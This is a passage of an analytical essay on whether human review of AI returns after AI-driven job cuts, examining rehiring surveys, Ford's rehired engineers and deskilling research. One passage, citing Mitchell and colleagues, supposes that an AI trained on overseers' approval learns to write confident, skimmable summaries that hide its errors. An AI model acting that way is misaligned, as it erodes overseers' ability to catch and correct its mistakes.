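Amazon has published nothing comparable, such as the number of changes that its second reviewers blocked. The workload gives some reason to doubt that adding a second reviewer helped. If AI tools double the number of changes and each change needs two reviewers instead of one, engineers have to do four times as many reviews. Unless Amazon gave them more time, they would have had to read each change faster, and two hurried reviewers may catch fewer problems than one careful reviewer. The engineer who followed the AI tool's bad advice was also formally a human check on that tool.

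Dedyaev suspects that oversight is stronger when a person makes the decision with the algorithm's help than when she approves a decision the algorithm has already made. Allegheny County supports this, but it is the only one of his six cases where published override data confirm the stronger kind of oversight. If he is right, a firm that adds a sign-off at the end of an automated process restores less oversight than one that gives the decision back to a person.

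### How fast review came back and who bore the errors

The three cases fall in the order we would expect if organisations restore human review mainly to avoid the harm that errors do to the organisations themselves.

| Case | Who bore most of the errors | Time until the first known step back | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon, through lost orders | About a week after the larger outage | Extra approvals due to end around June 2026, with no word on the outcome |
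| YouTube | Creators of wrongly removed videos | About six months | Return still partial in April 2021, with no later figures on human review |
| Michigan | People who claimed benefits | About two years, until automatic findings stopped | Compensation in 2024, with the extent of human review unclear |

In Michigan, false accusations brought in penalties, and Dedyaev reports that officials presented the growth of the penalty fund as an achievement. In the phone company example, each error cost the company at least something. Because Michigan could gain revenue from its errors, a purely financial calculation would never have led the state to restore human review, however many people it wrongly accused.

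But three cases are weak evidence, and YouTube's is barely comparable with the others because the pandemic largely determined when its reviewers could return, regardless of who bore the errors. YouTube also had its own reasons to want them back, since their decisions trained its systems and it depends on videos from the creators it was wronging. An organisation may therefore restore review even when the direct harm falls on others, if it needs the reviewers for something else.

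How quickly Amazon responded depends on when one starts counting. Its internal documents reportedly traced the trend of incidents back to the third quarter of 2025. The company therefore had smaller failures for months, and imposed the reset only after losing millions of orders in a single day. This fits the earlier point that the cost of errors may have to rise well above the cost of review before a firm acts, although Amazon may just have needed time to see the pattern.

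The errors also differed in how easily each organisation could detect them. Amazon knows within minutes when customers can't check out, whoever bears the loss. When YouTube removes a harmless video, the creator may appeal, and a person then reviews the video. Michigan counted false fraud findings as detected fraud, and because appeals were practically inaccessible, officials had few ways to learn that a finding was wrong. The state might have been slow to correct such errors even if it had been paying for them.

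## How common reversals are, and what the counts can show

Individual cases can't show how often firms reverse AI-related cuts, since most became public through something unusual, such as a union dispute or the loss of millions of orders. Several companies have therefore surveyed managers or workers. Published figures for reversals range from 5 percent to two thirds, and journalists often repeat that about a third of firms have brought people back. Some of these figures measure different things and could all be true, but at least one is almost certainly too high.

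### A third of which employers?

The best-known figure, 32 percent, comes from the staffing firm Robert Half's 2026 survey of about 2,000 US hiring managers. Robert Half's own summaries give it as "3 in 10". Fortune (2026) dates the survey to April, and UA.News' *19.1% of US workers asked to return after AI replacement* dates it to July. Accounts also differ on what the 32 percent is a percentage of.

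IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*, which relies on a Fast Company article, gives the fullest version of the question. It reports that 32 percent of all the managers said their organisation had eliminated a role or let someone go mainly because of productivity gains from AI or automation, and had later rehired for that exact role. Thubron, using data that Robert Half sent to CNBC, also treats the figure as a share of all US hiring managers.

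Dawn Fay, Robert Half's operational president, gave a narrower version to the Pittsburgh television station WPXI (2026), saying that 32 percent of the managers who had eliminated positions after implementing AI were rehiring for the same or similar roles. Robert Half has published both versions, the narrower one in *Navigating the AI era* and the wider one in *The AI hiring paradox*.

The two readings give very different results. Suppose that half of the 2,000 managers worked for organisations that had cut jobs because of AI. On the narrower reading, 320 of these 1,000 organisations would have restored a role. On the wider reading, 640 would have, so most firms that cut jobs would have reversed at least some of the cuts.

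The narrower reading is more likely, though only the questionnaire could settle this. Robert Half ran a similar survey of 1,365 hiring managers in Canada, and Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* says plainly that 34 percent of those who had eliminated positions added them back. If Robert Half asked the same question in both countries, similar results of 32 and 34 percent make sense. The wider reading would also mean that reversals are extremely common. If 39 percent of organisations had cut jobs because of AI, as another survey found in 2025, more than four fifths of them would have had to restore a role to reach 32 percent of all organisations.

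There is also a smaller discrepancy. TechSpot reports that about 29 percent of companies rehired for exactly the same roles, while IBTimes UK gives 32 percent for the exact role. The higher figure may include similar roles, but this is a guess, and IBTimes UK's wording contradicts it.

### Other surveys of employers

Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, surveyed 1,000 senior decision-makers at medium and large organisations in several countries in 2025. Digiworld News' *Falling expectation among business leaders that AI will replace people* reports that 39 percent had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI. Of those, 55 percent admitted to wrong decisions about the redundancies, which is about a fifth of all the leaders surveyed.

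Admitting to wrong decisions about redundancies is very different from rehiring people, and the admission is ambiguous. It could come from a leader who still thinks the company needed to lose 50 people but believes it picked the wrong 50. The headline of HRreview's *AI regret* presents the redundancies themselves as a mistake, although the article describes mistakes in "redundancy choices".

A later Orgvue survey did ask about rehiring. *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026) reports that 32 percent of organisations that had made redundancies on the promise of AI savings had been forced to rehire staff. If Robert Half's 32 percent has the narrower base, the two surveys agree almost exactly.

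Orgvue's result is less precise than it looks, though. Orgvue surveyed 300 human resources managers in the United States but doesn't say how many worked for organisations that had cut jobs because of AI. If 39 percent did, as in the earlier survey, the result is based on about 117 organisations, of which about 37 rehired. With a sample that small, the true share that rehired could be anywhere from about 24 to 40 percent, given sampling error alone. Orgvue published the result in March 2026 but collected the answers in September 2025, so it doesn't cover cuts that firms made in 2026.

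Careerminds, a workforce development firm, found the highest figure. According to Innovative Human Capital, Careerminds surveyed 600 human resources leaders on 12–14 February 2026, all of whom had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. Tilo (2026) reports that among organisations with AI-led layoffs, 32.7 percent had already rehired for between a quarter and a half of the roles they cut, and 35.6 percent for more than half. About two thirds had therefore rehired for at least a quarter of those roles.

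The Careerminds survey reports the share of cut roles that came back, which the other employer surveys leave out. If every firm had cut the same number of roles, its answers would mean that between 26 and 60 percent of all the cut roles returned. The lower figure is based on the bottom of each answer's range, with no roles restored at the remaining firms. The upper figure is based on the top of each range, with a quarter of roles restored at the remaining firms.

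The high reversal rate in the Careerminds survey fits its respondents' view of how the AI performed, since only 21.4 percent said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems. Yet Careerminds found twice as many firms reversing as Orgvue did, even though it counted only firms that had restored at least a quarter of the roles. The five months between the surveys and the difference in samples might explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it.

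### One in five workers

SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes an online survey of 2,036 employed adults, 1,029 in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom, which the research firm Propeller Insights ran for SHL, a maker of employment tests. People Matters dates the survey to June and July 2026. UA.News reports that 19.1 percent of US respondents said an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. The figure for both countries together was 16 percent, which implies about 13 percent in the United Kingdom.

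The headline of *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) presents the US figure as a share of workers whom AI had replaced, which would make it a kind of reversal rate. SmarterArticles, People Matters and UA.News describe it as a share of everyone surveyed. They are probably right, but the figure would then be too high to believe.

Only people who have lost a job to AI can be asked back, and two polls suggest that such losses are uncommon. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a nationally representative poll of 1,250 employed adults in which about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI. In the first quarter of 2026, Gallup asked people who were still unemployed after a layoff to describe the main reason for it in their own words, and only 1 percent named AI. Gallup's figure leaves out anyone who had already found work, including anyone whose old employer had taken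 them back.

The gap is even wider in absolute numbers. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19.1 percent would be about 30 million people. In 2025, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted nearly 55,000 job cuts that employers attributed to AI, according to The Washington Times (2026), and UA.News reports a count of 121,401 by October 2026. Challenger misses cuts that employers didn't announce or blamed on something else, but it is hard to believe it misses more than 150 for each one it finds.

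Hong's headline doesn't resolve the problem with the figure. If 3 percent of SHL's US respondents had lost a job to AI, that would be about 31 people, and 19.1 percent of them would be about six. SHL also published a separate figure for respondents aged 18 to 24, which would make no sense with a group that small.

More likely, many respondents understood "replaced" loosely. Someone whose manager gave part of her work to a chatbot, then asked her to take it back, might well say yes without having left the company. Careless answers could also add to the total. If one respondent in ten picked yes or no at random, about 5 percent of the sample would falsely answer yes, more than the 3 percent who really lost a job. SHL's figure may reflect widespread confusion about who does what after firms adopt AI, but it can't be used to estimate how often firms rehire people.

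### What company records show

All of these figures rely on survey answers. Visier, which makes software for managing workforce data, instead examined records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies worldwide. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that about 5.3 percent of laid-off employees eventually returned to their former employer.

Visier's figure covers layoffs for every reason, so it isn't a reversal rate for AI cuts. The figure had been fairly stable since 2018, well before chatbots could do customer service, and then rose somewhat. Andrea Derler, a principal at Visier, told Axios that the cause of the rise was hard to determine. Axios's headline is also a strange description of the figure, since nearly 95 in 100 of the people these companies laid off had not come back, although other people may have taken over their jobs.

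Researchers could get a better answer by matching payroll records with data on which firms adopt AI and which later stop using it. They could then compare staffing at firms that dropped a system with staffing at similar firms that kept one, without relying on managers to remember or admit what happened. To learn whether oversight returned, they would still need to know what the people brought back did.

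| Source | Who or what it covered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, United States | About 2,000 hiring managers | Organisations that restored a role | 32%, probably of those that had cut |
| Robert Half, Canada | 1,365 hiring managers | Organisations that restored a role | 34% of those that had cut |
| Orgvue, 2025 | 1,000 senior leaders in several countries | Leaders who admitted wrong decisions | 55% of those that had cut |
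| Orgvue, published 2026 | 300 US human resources managers | Organisations that had to rehire | 32% of those that had cut |
| Careerminds | 600 human resources leaders with recent layoffs | Organisations that restored at least a quarter of the roles | 68% of those with AI-led layoffs |
| SHL, United States | 1,029 workers | Workers whom an employer replaced and then asked back | 19.1%, probably of all respondents |
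| Visier | Records from 142 companies | People who returned to their former employer | 5.3% of those laid off for any reason |

### How 5 percent and 32 percent can both be true

A company that cuts 50 jobs and restores one can truthfully tell Robert Half that it has brought back a role. The share of firms that restore any jobs can therefore be far higher than the share of jobs restored.

The share of firms reporting a reversal can be much larger than the share of laid-off people who return. Suppose each laid-off person has a 5.3 percent chance of returning, which is Visier's figure, independently of the others. If each firm laid off seven people, about 32 percent of firms could report that at least one came back (1 − 0.947⁷ ≈ 0.32), even though about 95 percent of the people stayed away. If each firm laid off 30 people, about four fifths of firms could report a reversal.

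The example matches the 32 percent figure only because it happens to use the number seven, and the share of roles that return is probably higher than 5.3 percent, because managers also count roles filled by newcomers. But the example shows why the share of firms is a poor guide to how much of a cut remains. The share of the lost work that people do again is more useful for judging human oversight. Only Careerminds comes close to measuring that share, and its figure is so much higher than Visier's that the choice of unit can't explain the whole gap.

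The surveys also let managers decide what counts as an AI cut. The managers Orgvue surveyed most often gave economic conditions (43 percent) or restructuring (31 percent) as the main reason for redundancies, and 69 percent said AI was being used to justify a broader range of changes. If a firm cuts staff in a slump, tells investors that its new AI system made the cuts possible, and rehires when orders pick up, a survey may count this as an AI reversal even though nobody's opinion of the AI has changed. This probably happens fairly often, since 38 percent of the Canadian managers who had restored roles gave rising business demand as a reason.

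Such a firm brought people back once the pressure eased, which is some evidence against stickiness. But if AI never took over their work, the case can't show whether people return to work that AI is doing.

Most of the sponsors also have something to sell to a firm that regrets its cuts. Robert Half supplies staff and presents its 3 in 10 figure on a page about the advantages of working with a staffing firm. Orgvue's chief product officer, Jessica Modrall, called the failures "a workforce intelligence problem", which her company's software is meant to solve. Careerminds promotes a platform that maps employees' skills, and SHL sells ways of assessing them.

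Each sponsor decided what to ask and what to release, and none would gain much from announcing that AI cuts had gone smoothly. Averaging their results wouldn't remove any bias, because they all have a reason to favor the same conclusion. The figures may still be accurate, and Orgvue did publish its finding that AI was seldom the main reason for redundancies.

### How many returning people check the AI

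The published results include little about oversight. The nearest figure comes from Robert Half's survey, in which 38 percent of US managers whose organisations had restored roles gave as a reason that AI had needed more human oversight or quality control than expected. On the narrower reading of the 32 percent, about one in eight organisations that cut jobs because of AI (0.38 × 0.32 ≈ 0.12) restored a role at least partly for this reason.

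Even one in eight is probably too high an estimate of how many restored review. A manager's reason for hiring someone may differ from the work that person ends up doing, and managers could evidently give more than one reason. The most common, given by 40 percent, was institutional knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace. A company that rehires an account manager because she knows the clients may never ask her to check a chatbot's answers.

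People may also be doing more review without any reversal. In a separate Robert Half survey of 1,005 Canadian workers, those using generative AI spent a third of their time on a task checking the AI's accuracy and refining the result. Refining includes work other than checking, and the person who asked for a draft may overlook its errors. Still, a count of rehired staff would leave out this work, just as it would leave out the rewritten entry-level jobs at IBM.

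### Two forecasts that circulate as findings

Articles about firms rehiring after AI layoffs often repeat a forecast that half of such layoffs will be reversed. The forecast has two versions, which measure different things.

The research firm Forrester predicted in late 2025 that companies would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they attributed to AI. It expected many of the jobs to return offshore or at significantly lower pay, as The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* reports. Many of these reversals would be substitutions, in the terms used earlier.

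Gartner, another research firm, made its prediction in February 2026 about companies rather than layoffs. According to TechSpot, Gartner predicted that half of the businesses that eliminated customer service positions would refill them under new job titles by 2027. IBTimes UK reports that the prediction applies to all companies that blamed job cuts on AI. Each company might restore only a few jobs, so Gartner could be right even if most of the jobs never returned.

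In October 2025 Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders, and only 20 percent had reduced headcount as they moved to AI. That is about 64 organisations, so if the forecast held among them, about 32 would refill jobs. Fortune (2026) describes a different study, in which 80 percent of surveyed businesses that had piloted AI or autonomous technology reported workforce reductions. The two results are compatible because the second study covers only businesses that had tried such technology and apparently looks beyond customer service. Those businesses cut jobs whether or not the technology was producing returns. If returns had so little influence on the decision to cut, disappointing returns may not be enough to bring people back.

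The Next Web also credits Forrester with a finding that 55 percent of employers regret laying people off for AI. Orgvue had reported the same percentage for leaders who admitted wrong decisions. Forrester may have been citing Orgvue's survey, so the two figures shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Hidden reversals, popular stories and recent cuts

SHL's Lucy Beaumont told the Associated Press that shareholders may have loved the original cuts. That would give managers a reason to reverse them quietly. An anonymous survey reduces this problem, but new job titles can hide a reversal even from the respondent. If a company eliminates "customer service agents" and later hires "client resolution specialists" to do the same work, its personnel manager may honestly say that it never restored the role.

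Press coverage, on the other hand, makes reversals look more common, because it favours them over cuts that last and repeats the same cases. Klarna and Ford both appear in the articles by the Associated Press, Thubron, UA.News and IBTimes UK, so someone who reads all four may have learned of only two companies. Once the "AI boomerang" had a name, journalists also had a reason to look for more examples, so the number of stories could rise without any rise in reversals.

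The delay between a cut and its reversal is probably the largest source of error, and it makes cuts look more permanent than they are. Challenger's two counts add up to about 176,000 AI-attributed job cuts, more than two thirds of them from 2026. Suppose firms will reverse half of these cuts, each after 15 months, about as long as Klarna took. A count at the end of October 2026 would find reversals only among cuts made before August 2025. If the 2025 cuts were spread evenly over the year, about 32,000 were made before August, and firms would have reversed 16,000 of them. The count would therefore show that firms had reversed 9 percent of all the cuts, although they would eventually reverse 50 percent.

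Many firms also can't yet know whether their cuts were a mistake. S&P Global reports that only 37 percent of AI initiatives launched in the past year are live and delivering value. A firm that cut staff in anticipation of one of the other initiatives may not yet have seen how well the AI works.

Careerminds' survey suggests that reversals come faster than in this example, since 52.1 percent of respondents said they had rehired within six months. But Careerminds asked about layoffs in the past 12 months, so a reversal that took 15 months couldn't appear in the results. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing cuts of the same age, for example by asking in early 2028 what share of the cuts made in early 2026 had been reversed. They would also have to check whether the restored roles still existed, because a survey that asks whether a firm ever rehired will count roles it has since cut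 again.

Nearly all of these counts leave out companies that stop recruiting junior staff because of AI, since this involves no layoffs that could later be reversed. UA.News cites a study by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of less exposed workers the same age. Firms could rehire every experienced employee they had laid off without narrowing this gap.

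### What twelve headlines can show

News stories are an unreliable guide to how common reversals are. Suppose firms make 1,000 AI-related cuts, and reverse 10 percent of them if cuts tend to last or 50 percent if cuts are easily undone. The press reports between 2 and 20 percent of the reversals, but nobody knows the exact share.

| | Sticky world | Reversible world |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 100 | 500 |
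| Expected headlines if the press reports 2% of them | 2 | 10 |
| Expected headlines if the press reports 20% of them | 20 | 100 |

Seeing 12 headlines is consistent with both the sticky world and the reversible one. The press would have reported 12 percent of the reversals in the sticky world and 2.4 percent in the reversible one, and both shares lie within the assumed range.

Whether the 12 headlines make one world more probable than the other depends on what one assumes about the share of reversals that journalists report. If every share between 2 and 20 percent is equally likely, the expected number of headlines is spread evenly from 2 to 20 in the sticky world and from 10 to 100 in the reversible one. Ignoring chance variation, 12 headlines would then be about five times as probable in the sticky world. If instead the share is as likely to fall between 2 and 4 percent as between 4 and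 8 percent, and so on for each doubling, 12 headlines are equally probable in both worlds.

A list of stories about firms reversing staff cuts, whether long or short, therefore can't settle whether most cuts last. In this example, only a count well above 20 or well below 10 would distinguish between the worlds.

### What a random sample of cuts could show

A small random sample would be more informative than a large collection of news stories. Suppose a researcher randomly picks 30 of the 1,000 cuts, all old enough to have been reversed, checks what happened to each, and finds that firms reversed nine.

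She can compare the two worlds with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this result in the reversible world divided by its probability in the sticky world. The number of ways to pick nine cuts out of 30 is the same in both worlds and cancels out, so the ratio is 0.5³⁰ ÷ (0.1⁹ × 0.9²¹) ≈ 8.5. A reader who had thought the sticky world three times as likely as the reversible one should now favour the reversible world by nearly three to one.

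Neither the reversible world nor the sticky one fits the sample well. The probability of exactly nine reversals is only about 1.3 percent in the reversible world and 0.16 percent in the sticky one. If firms reversed 30 percent of cuts, the probability would be about 16 percent, or 12 times as high as in the reversible world. The ratio of 8.5 therefore shows only that the reversible world fits better than the sticky one, not that firms reverse half of their cuts.

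The researcher should therefore estimate a range of plausible rates instead of choosing between two. With nine reversals out of 30, the range is roughly 17 to 48 percent. With 90 out of 300, it would narrow to about 25 to 35 percent. At a rate of 30 percent, lasting cuts would outnumber reversals by more than two to one, but reversals would still be fairly common, so neither "sticky" nor "reversible" would be a good summary.

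The hard part is getting a list to sample from. The announcements behind Challenger's count would be a reasonable start, since firms make them before anyone knows whether the cut will last. A researcher could follow up on each announcement after two years and ask how many people do the work, whether anyone checks the AI's output and whether that person can stop it. The list would leave out firms that shrink as Klarna mostly did, by not replacing people who leave.

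## What is lost while people are away

Suppose the phone company dismisses its ten refund reviewers and, two years later, hires ten people with the same authority, who read as many transcripts. The new team may still miss errors that the old one would have caught, even though the reversal is complete by the measures used so far.

The original reviewers may have retired or found better jobs, taking their knowledge of the work with them. For instance, they may have known that the company once promised free roaming to customers on an old price plan, in a letter that nobody entered in the database. The new reviewers may know the price plans but not how to spot the bot's mistakes, a skill that takes practice and changes with each version of the bot. The company may also no longer employ junior billing staff who could become reviewers and take over when these ten leave. A firm can restore one of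 these things without the others, so an agency might supply ten people by Monday who don't know about the roaming promise.

### Ford's 350 engineers

Ford announced in June 2026 that it had taken on 350 veteran engineers over three years to deal with its quality problems. Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* reports that many were former employees and others came from suppliers. The 350 also include some engineers who had never left. Ford's release, quoted in Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*, gives a figure of about 300 for the vehicle engineering division.

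Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, said the company had relied more and more on automated quality systems and hadn't got the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought it could give AI its design requirements and get a high-quality product. Requirements leave out much of what engineers learn from watching earlier designs fail. For example, they might state the temperature a hose must withstand, while an engineer remembers that a clip in that position works loose after two winters. According to Jacobs's *Ford learned the hard way that AI can't replace experienced engineers*, much of this knowledge was undocumented and never reached the AI's training data because the engineers left first.

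Ford has not said that it dismissed these engineers because of AI. Poon was vague about why they had left, according to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026), which adds that Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried positions since 2020. Fox 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* refers to "AI-related layoffs" but doesn't quote anyone at Ford describing them that way. The case therefore can't be counted as a reversal of AI layoffs, but it is better evidence of what it takes to rebuild expertise that a company lost while coming to depend on automated tools.

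The new role of Ford's engineers is closer to review than anything Klarna is known to have restored. Ford told Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, that they serve as "internal auditors" and run mandatory weekly design reviews to find likely failures before a design reaches the factory. They also train junior staff and reprogram the AI tools, so they can correct the AI. It is unclear how much of the work they review comes from AI, and checking a colleague's drawing isn't oversight of AI.

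Ford has kept automating at the same time. Its AI vision system checks hose and electrical connections on the assembly line in 33 plants and alerts an operator when it finds a fault. Ford has also added more than 100,000 AI-driven software tests and a 40-person software quality team.

The results look good, at least for new cars. JD Power (2026), a market research firm, ranked Ford first among mass-market brands, with 152 problems per 100 vehicles in the first 90 days of ownership. A year earlier, Ford had ranked tenth among mainstream brands, with more problems than the industry average of 192. Ford's count therefore fell by more than 40, while the industry average fell by 17. This suggests that something at Ford worked, but the ranking doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the engineers and how much from the new tests, the software team or other changes.

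Recalls give a less favourable picture. Ford had issued 51 by late June 2026, more than twice as many as any other carmaker, covering more than 11 million vehicles. But recalls are also hard to interpret, because people who look harder for defects will find more of them, including in cars built before they were hired. Ford attributed the rise in its recalls in 2025 to a strategy of finding and fixing defects quickly, and said it had more than doubled its team of safety and technical experts in two years.

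Ford could recover some of the missing knowledge because the people who had it were still working elsewhere or willing to return. It also had an unusually strong reason to pay for them. Rogelberg puts the cost of recalls at $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. Even at $200,000 each, 350 engineers would cost $70 million a year, less than 2 percent of the cost of recalls.

Other firms have noticed similar gaps. In the Careerminds survey, 32.9 percent of human resources respondents said that critical skills had left with the people they laid off, and 28.1 percent said the remaining staff couldn't fill the gap. Managers may also underestimate such losses. Betsy Summers, an analyst at Forrester, told the Associated Press that companies overlook work outside formal job descriptions, such as sensing a colleague's mood or calling an impromptu meeting. A company that never recorded this work can't easily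 tell whether the replacements are doing it.

### What workers ask for before they return

Most people would apparently go back to a former employer, but not on the old terms. According to People Matters, SHL asked US workers what they would want before returning after a layoff. Nearly half wanted a significant pay rise, 43 percent wanted written guarantees of job security, 40 percent wanted full openness about how AI would affect their role, and 30 percent wanted an apology or acknowledgement from the company's leaders. Only 6.6 percent would refuse under any circumstances. The question must have been hypothetical for most respondents, since few people have lost a job to AI, and people who need the income might accept less than they said in the survey.

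A company is slower to restore oversight if it has to pay returning reviewers more. In the earlier example, the phone company brings its reviewers back only if errors cost more than $1.2m a year. If it has to pay them 20 percent more, three years of restored review cost $4.2m instead of $3.6m, and the threshold rises to $1.4m a year.

A written guarantee would make restored oversight last longer, because without one the company can hire reviewers for a year and dismiss them when a better bot arrives. But a guarantee could also discourage the company from restoring oversight, since it would have to pay the reviewers even if the new bot made them unnecessary. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown, suggests a compromise in which returning workers ask for a one-year renewable contract, with a payment if the company ends the job early.

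Firms may not offer these terms. The Next Web points out that if jobs come back offshore or at lower pay, as Forrester expects, the worker rather than the employer bears the cost of the correction. People with the best alternatives would be the first to turn down such an offer, and they may well be the ones who knew the most. A firm could then fill every position cheaply without recovering the ability it lost.

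### Skill that fades when AI does the work

Keeping the same people doesn't guarantee that their skill survives either, suggests a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Catrinescu (2026) summarises in *The Capability Transfer*. The study covered four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors detect growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the system in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after.

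Across 1,443 such procedures, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the effect could be small or very large. Each of the nineteen doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and the researchers warned that the two groups of patients might have differed. After the AI was introduced, doctors may have used it mainly for the patients they thought most likely to have growths. The patients they examined without it would then have had fewer growths to find, and the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before. The link with AI remained after a statistical adjustment for other factors, but the researchers could adjust only for factors they had recorded.

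The study also can't show how long the loss lasts. Catrinescu notes, crediting Jeremy McEntire, that three months is shorter than the time it usually takes a doctor to learn of a missed growth, for example when a cancer appears between screenings. The doctors might have become less attentive and recovered once they learned of a miss. To find out whether the skill returns, researchers would have to follow doctors for a long period after they go back to working without AI.

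How people use AI may matter as much as whether they use it. Catrinescu also describes an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand high-school students to one of two versions of an AI tutor or to none. The unrestricted version raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. The other version, which withheld solutions and prompted students to work through problems themselves, raised practice scores by 127 percent without lowering exam scores. Both versions used the same model, so the difference came from how the tutor helped. Because the students were learning new material for one course, the experiment doesn't show whether using AI erodes skills people already have.

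Catching an AI's errors depends partly on being willing to doubt it. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro gave people AI advice on questions designed so that the advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment, people answered "I don't know" 35 percent of the time without AI, but only 1 percent of the time when the advice appeared automatically. Across the experiments in which people weren't paid for accuracy, correct answers fell from 27.5 to 9.2 percent with AI, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying people to be accurate helped but didn't remove the AI's effect.

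The researchers concluded that AI reduced people's willingness to use their judgement, but not their ability to. This is fairly good news for restoring oversight, because willingness could return as soon as people answer on their own. But a reviewer rehired to check a company's AI will usually have the AI's answer in front of her. The experiments also don't show what happens when the advice is usually right, as it is with most systems that firms choose to deploy.

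### When checking wears down the checker

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get. Operators are then least prepared in the rare cases when the system fails and they have to step in.

They argue that a person overseeing AI agents has fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives herself. She loses track of what the system is doing and relies on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, or that an agent will do what its plan describes. As their understanding fades, they find it harder to fix even simple problems.

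Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on signals of human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers treat that approval as success, the system may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Its errors would then be harder to notice, so even a fresh team of reviewers would have a harder job than the team it replaced.

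If they are right, people who stay in their jobs can also lose the ability to oversee AI. For example, one of the phone company's reviewers might leave and spend two years resolving billing disputes by hand at another firm, while a colleague stays and approves hundreds of the bot's refunds a day. The reviewer who left may then be better at noticing a wrong refund, although she doesn't know the latest version of the bot.

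The paper states a position and reports no new experiment. Much of the evidence it cites comes from people who use AI to do their own work, not from people employed to check the AI's output. Some of the losses it covers can also be undone much faster than others. A tired reviewer may recover after a night's sleep, but one who has forgotten how roaming charges work has to relearn them.

Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks and rotation to protect attention, and regular work without AI to preserve skill. They also suggest that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and that managers retrain those who miss errors planted as a test. If these measures work, the damage comes from how organisations set up the job, and overseeing AI need not cause it.

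One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users judge the results of a search engine but have to authorise the actions of an agent, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The difference is real, but only studies of overseers over several years could settle whether people will adapt.

### Where the next experts come from

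Even if every expert returned with her skill intact, firms would eventually need successors. *The Capability Transfer* models a firm with junior and senior staff, in which AI takes over routine work that juniors used to learn from. In the model, skill S runs from 0 to 1 and changes according to

dS/dt = κ[(1 − u) − S]

where u is how much of the work a person delegates to AI and κ is how fast she learns or forgets. Someone who delegates half of her work drifts towards a skill of 0.5. With the paper's value of κ, 0.2 a year, a worker closes a little under a fifth of the gap each year.

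Catrinescu counts a worker as senior if her skill is at least 0.9 and, for simplicity, keeps the skill of seniors at 1. If the equation were applied to seniors, one who delegated half of her work for three years would see her skill fall from 1 to about 0.77. It would recover once she worked unaided again, but would take about four years to get back to 0.9. These figures follow from assumed values, not measurements.

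The model's main assumption is that juniors become seniors only by working without AI on tasks that the AI can't do reliably. The rate at which juniors become seniors therefore depends on how many juniors there are, how much they work unaided and how much suitable work remains. In the baseline projection for 2035, the firm has 96 percent as many juniors as in 2022, they do 43 percent of their work unaided, and 87 percent as much suitable work remains. Together, these reduce the rate to a little over a third of the original (0.96 × 0.43 × 0.87 ≈ 0.36). The firm runs short of seniors in 2032, and by 2050 about 9 percent of its work goes undone because it has too few of them. Turning an average junior into a senior takes 4.9 years at the start and 9 years by 2035, because juniors have learned less by then.

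Nearly all of this decline in training comes from juniors delegating their work, since the number of juniors and the supply of suitable work barely change. So the firm could undo much of it by having juniors work unaided. In one scenario it gives them a fifth of the work that AI can't do, which raises the rate of training from 36 to 59 percent of its original level. But the juniors' mistakes and slower work reduce each year's output by about 4 percent, and Catrinescu expects that managers judged on current output won't accept this loss.

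The dates depend heavily on values that nobody has measured, such as how quickly AI companies learn to automate expert work. The model also assumes that a firm can't hire seniors from outside, although Ford did. This assumption matters less if all firms stop training people at once, because the outside supply then shrinks too. The model doesn't fit current data especially well either. It implies that firms in mid-2026 need 17 to 31 percent fewer seniors than in 2022, while payroll data show employment of experienced workers in the most exposed occupations flat or rising. Catrinescu attributes the difference to growing demand and to firms keeping staff they don't strictly need.

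There is better evidence that firms are hiring fewer beginners. Stanford researchers found an employment gap for young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. The gap widened from 15 to 19 percent in a year, and there was no comparable gap for experienced workers. AI may explain only part of the wider weakness in youth employment. The European Central Bank attributes the weakness in the euro area to a cooling economy, and the OECD thinks language models have played a limited role.

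The most important doubt for human oversight is whether juniors learn only from unaided work. Someone who works with an AI system every day and bears the consequences of its mistakes may learn exactly where it fails, which is what a reviewer needs to know. Catrinescu accepts this as the sharpest question the paper leaves open, and adds that the junior has to bear the consequences. If a senior signs off everything an agent does and takes the blame for its mistakes, the senior learns from them instead of the junior.

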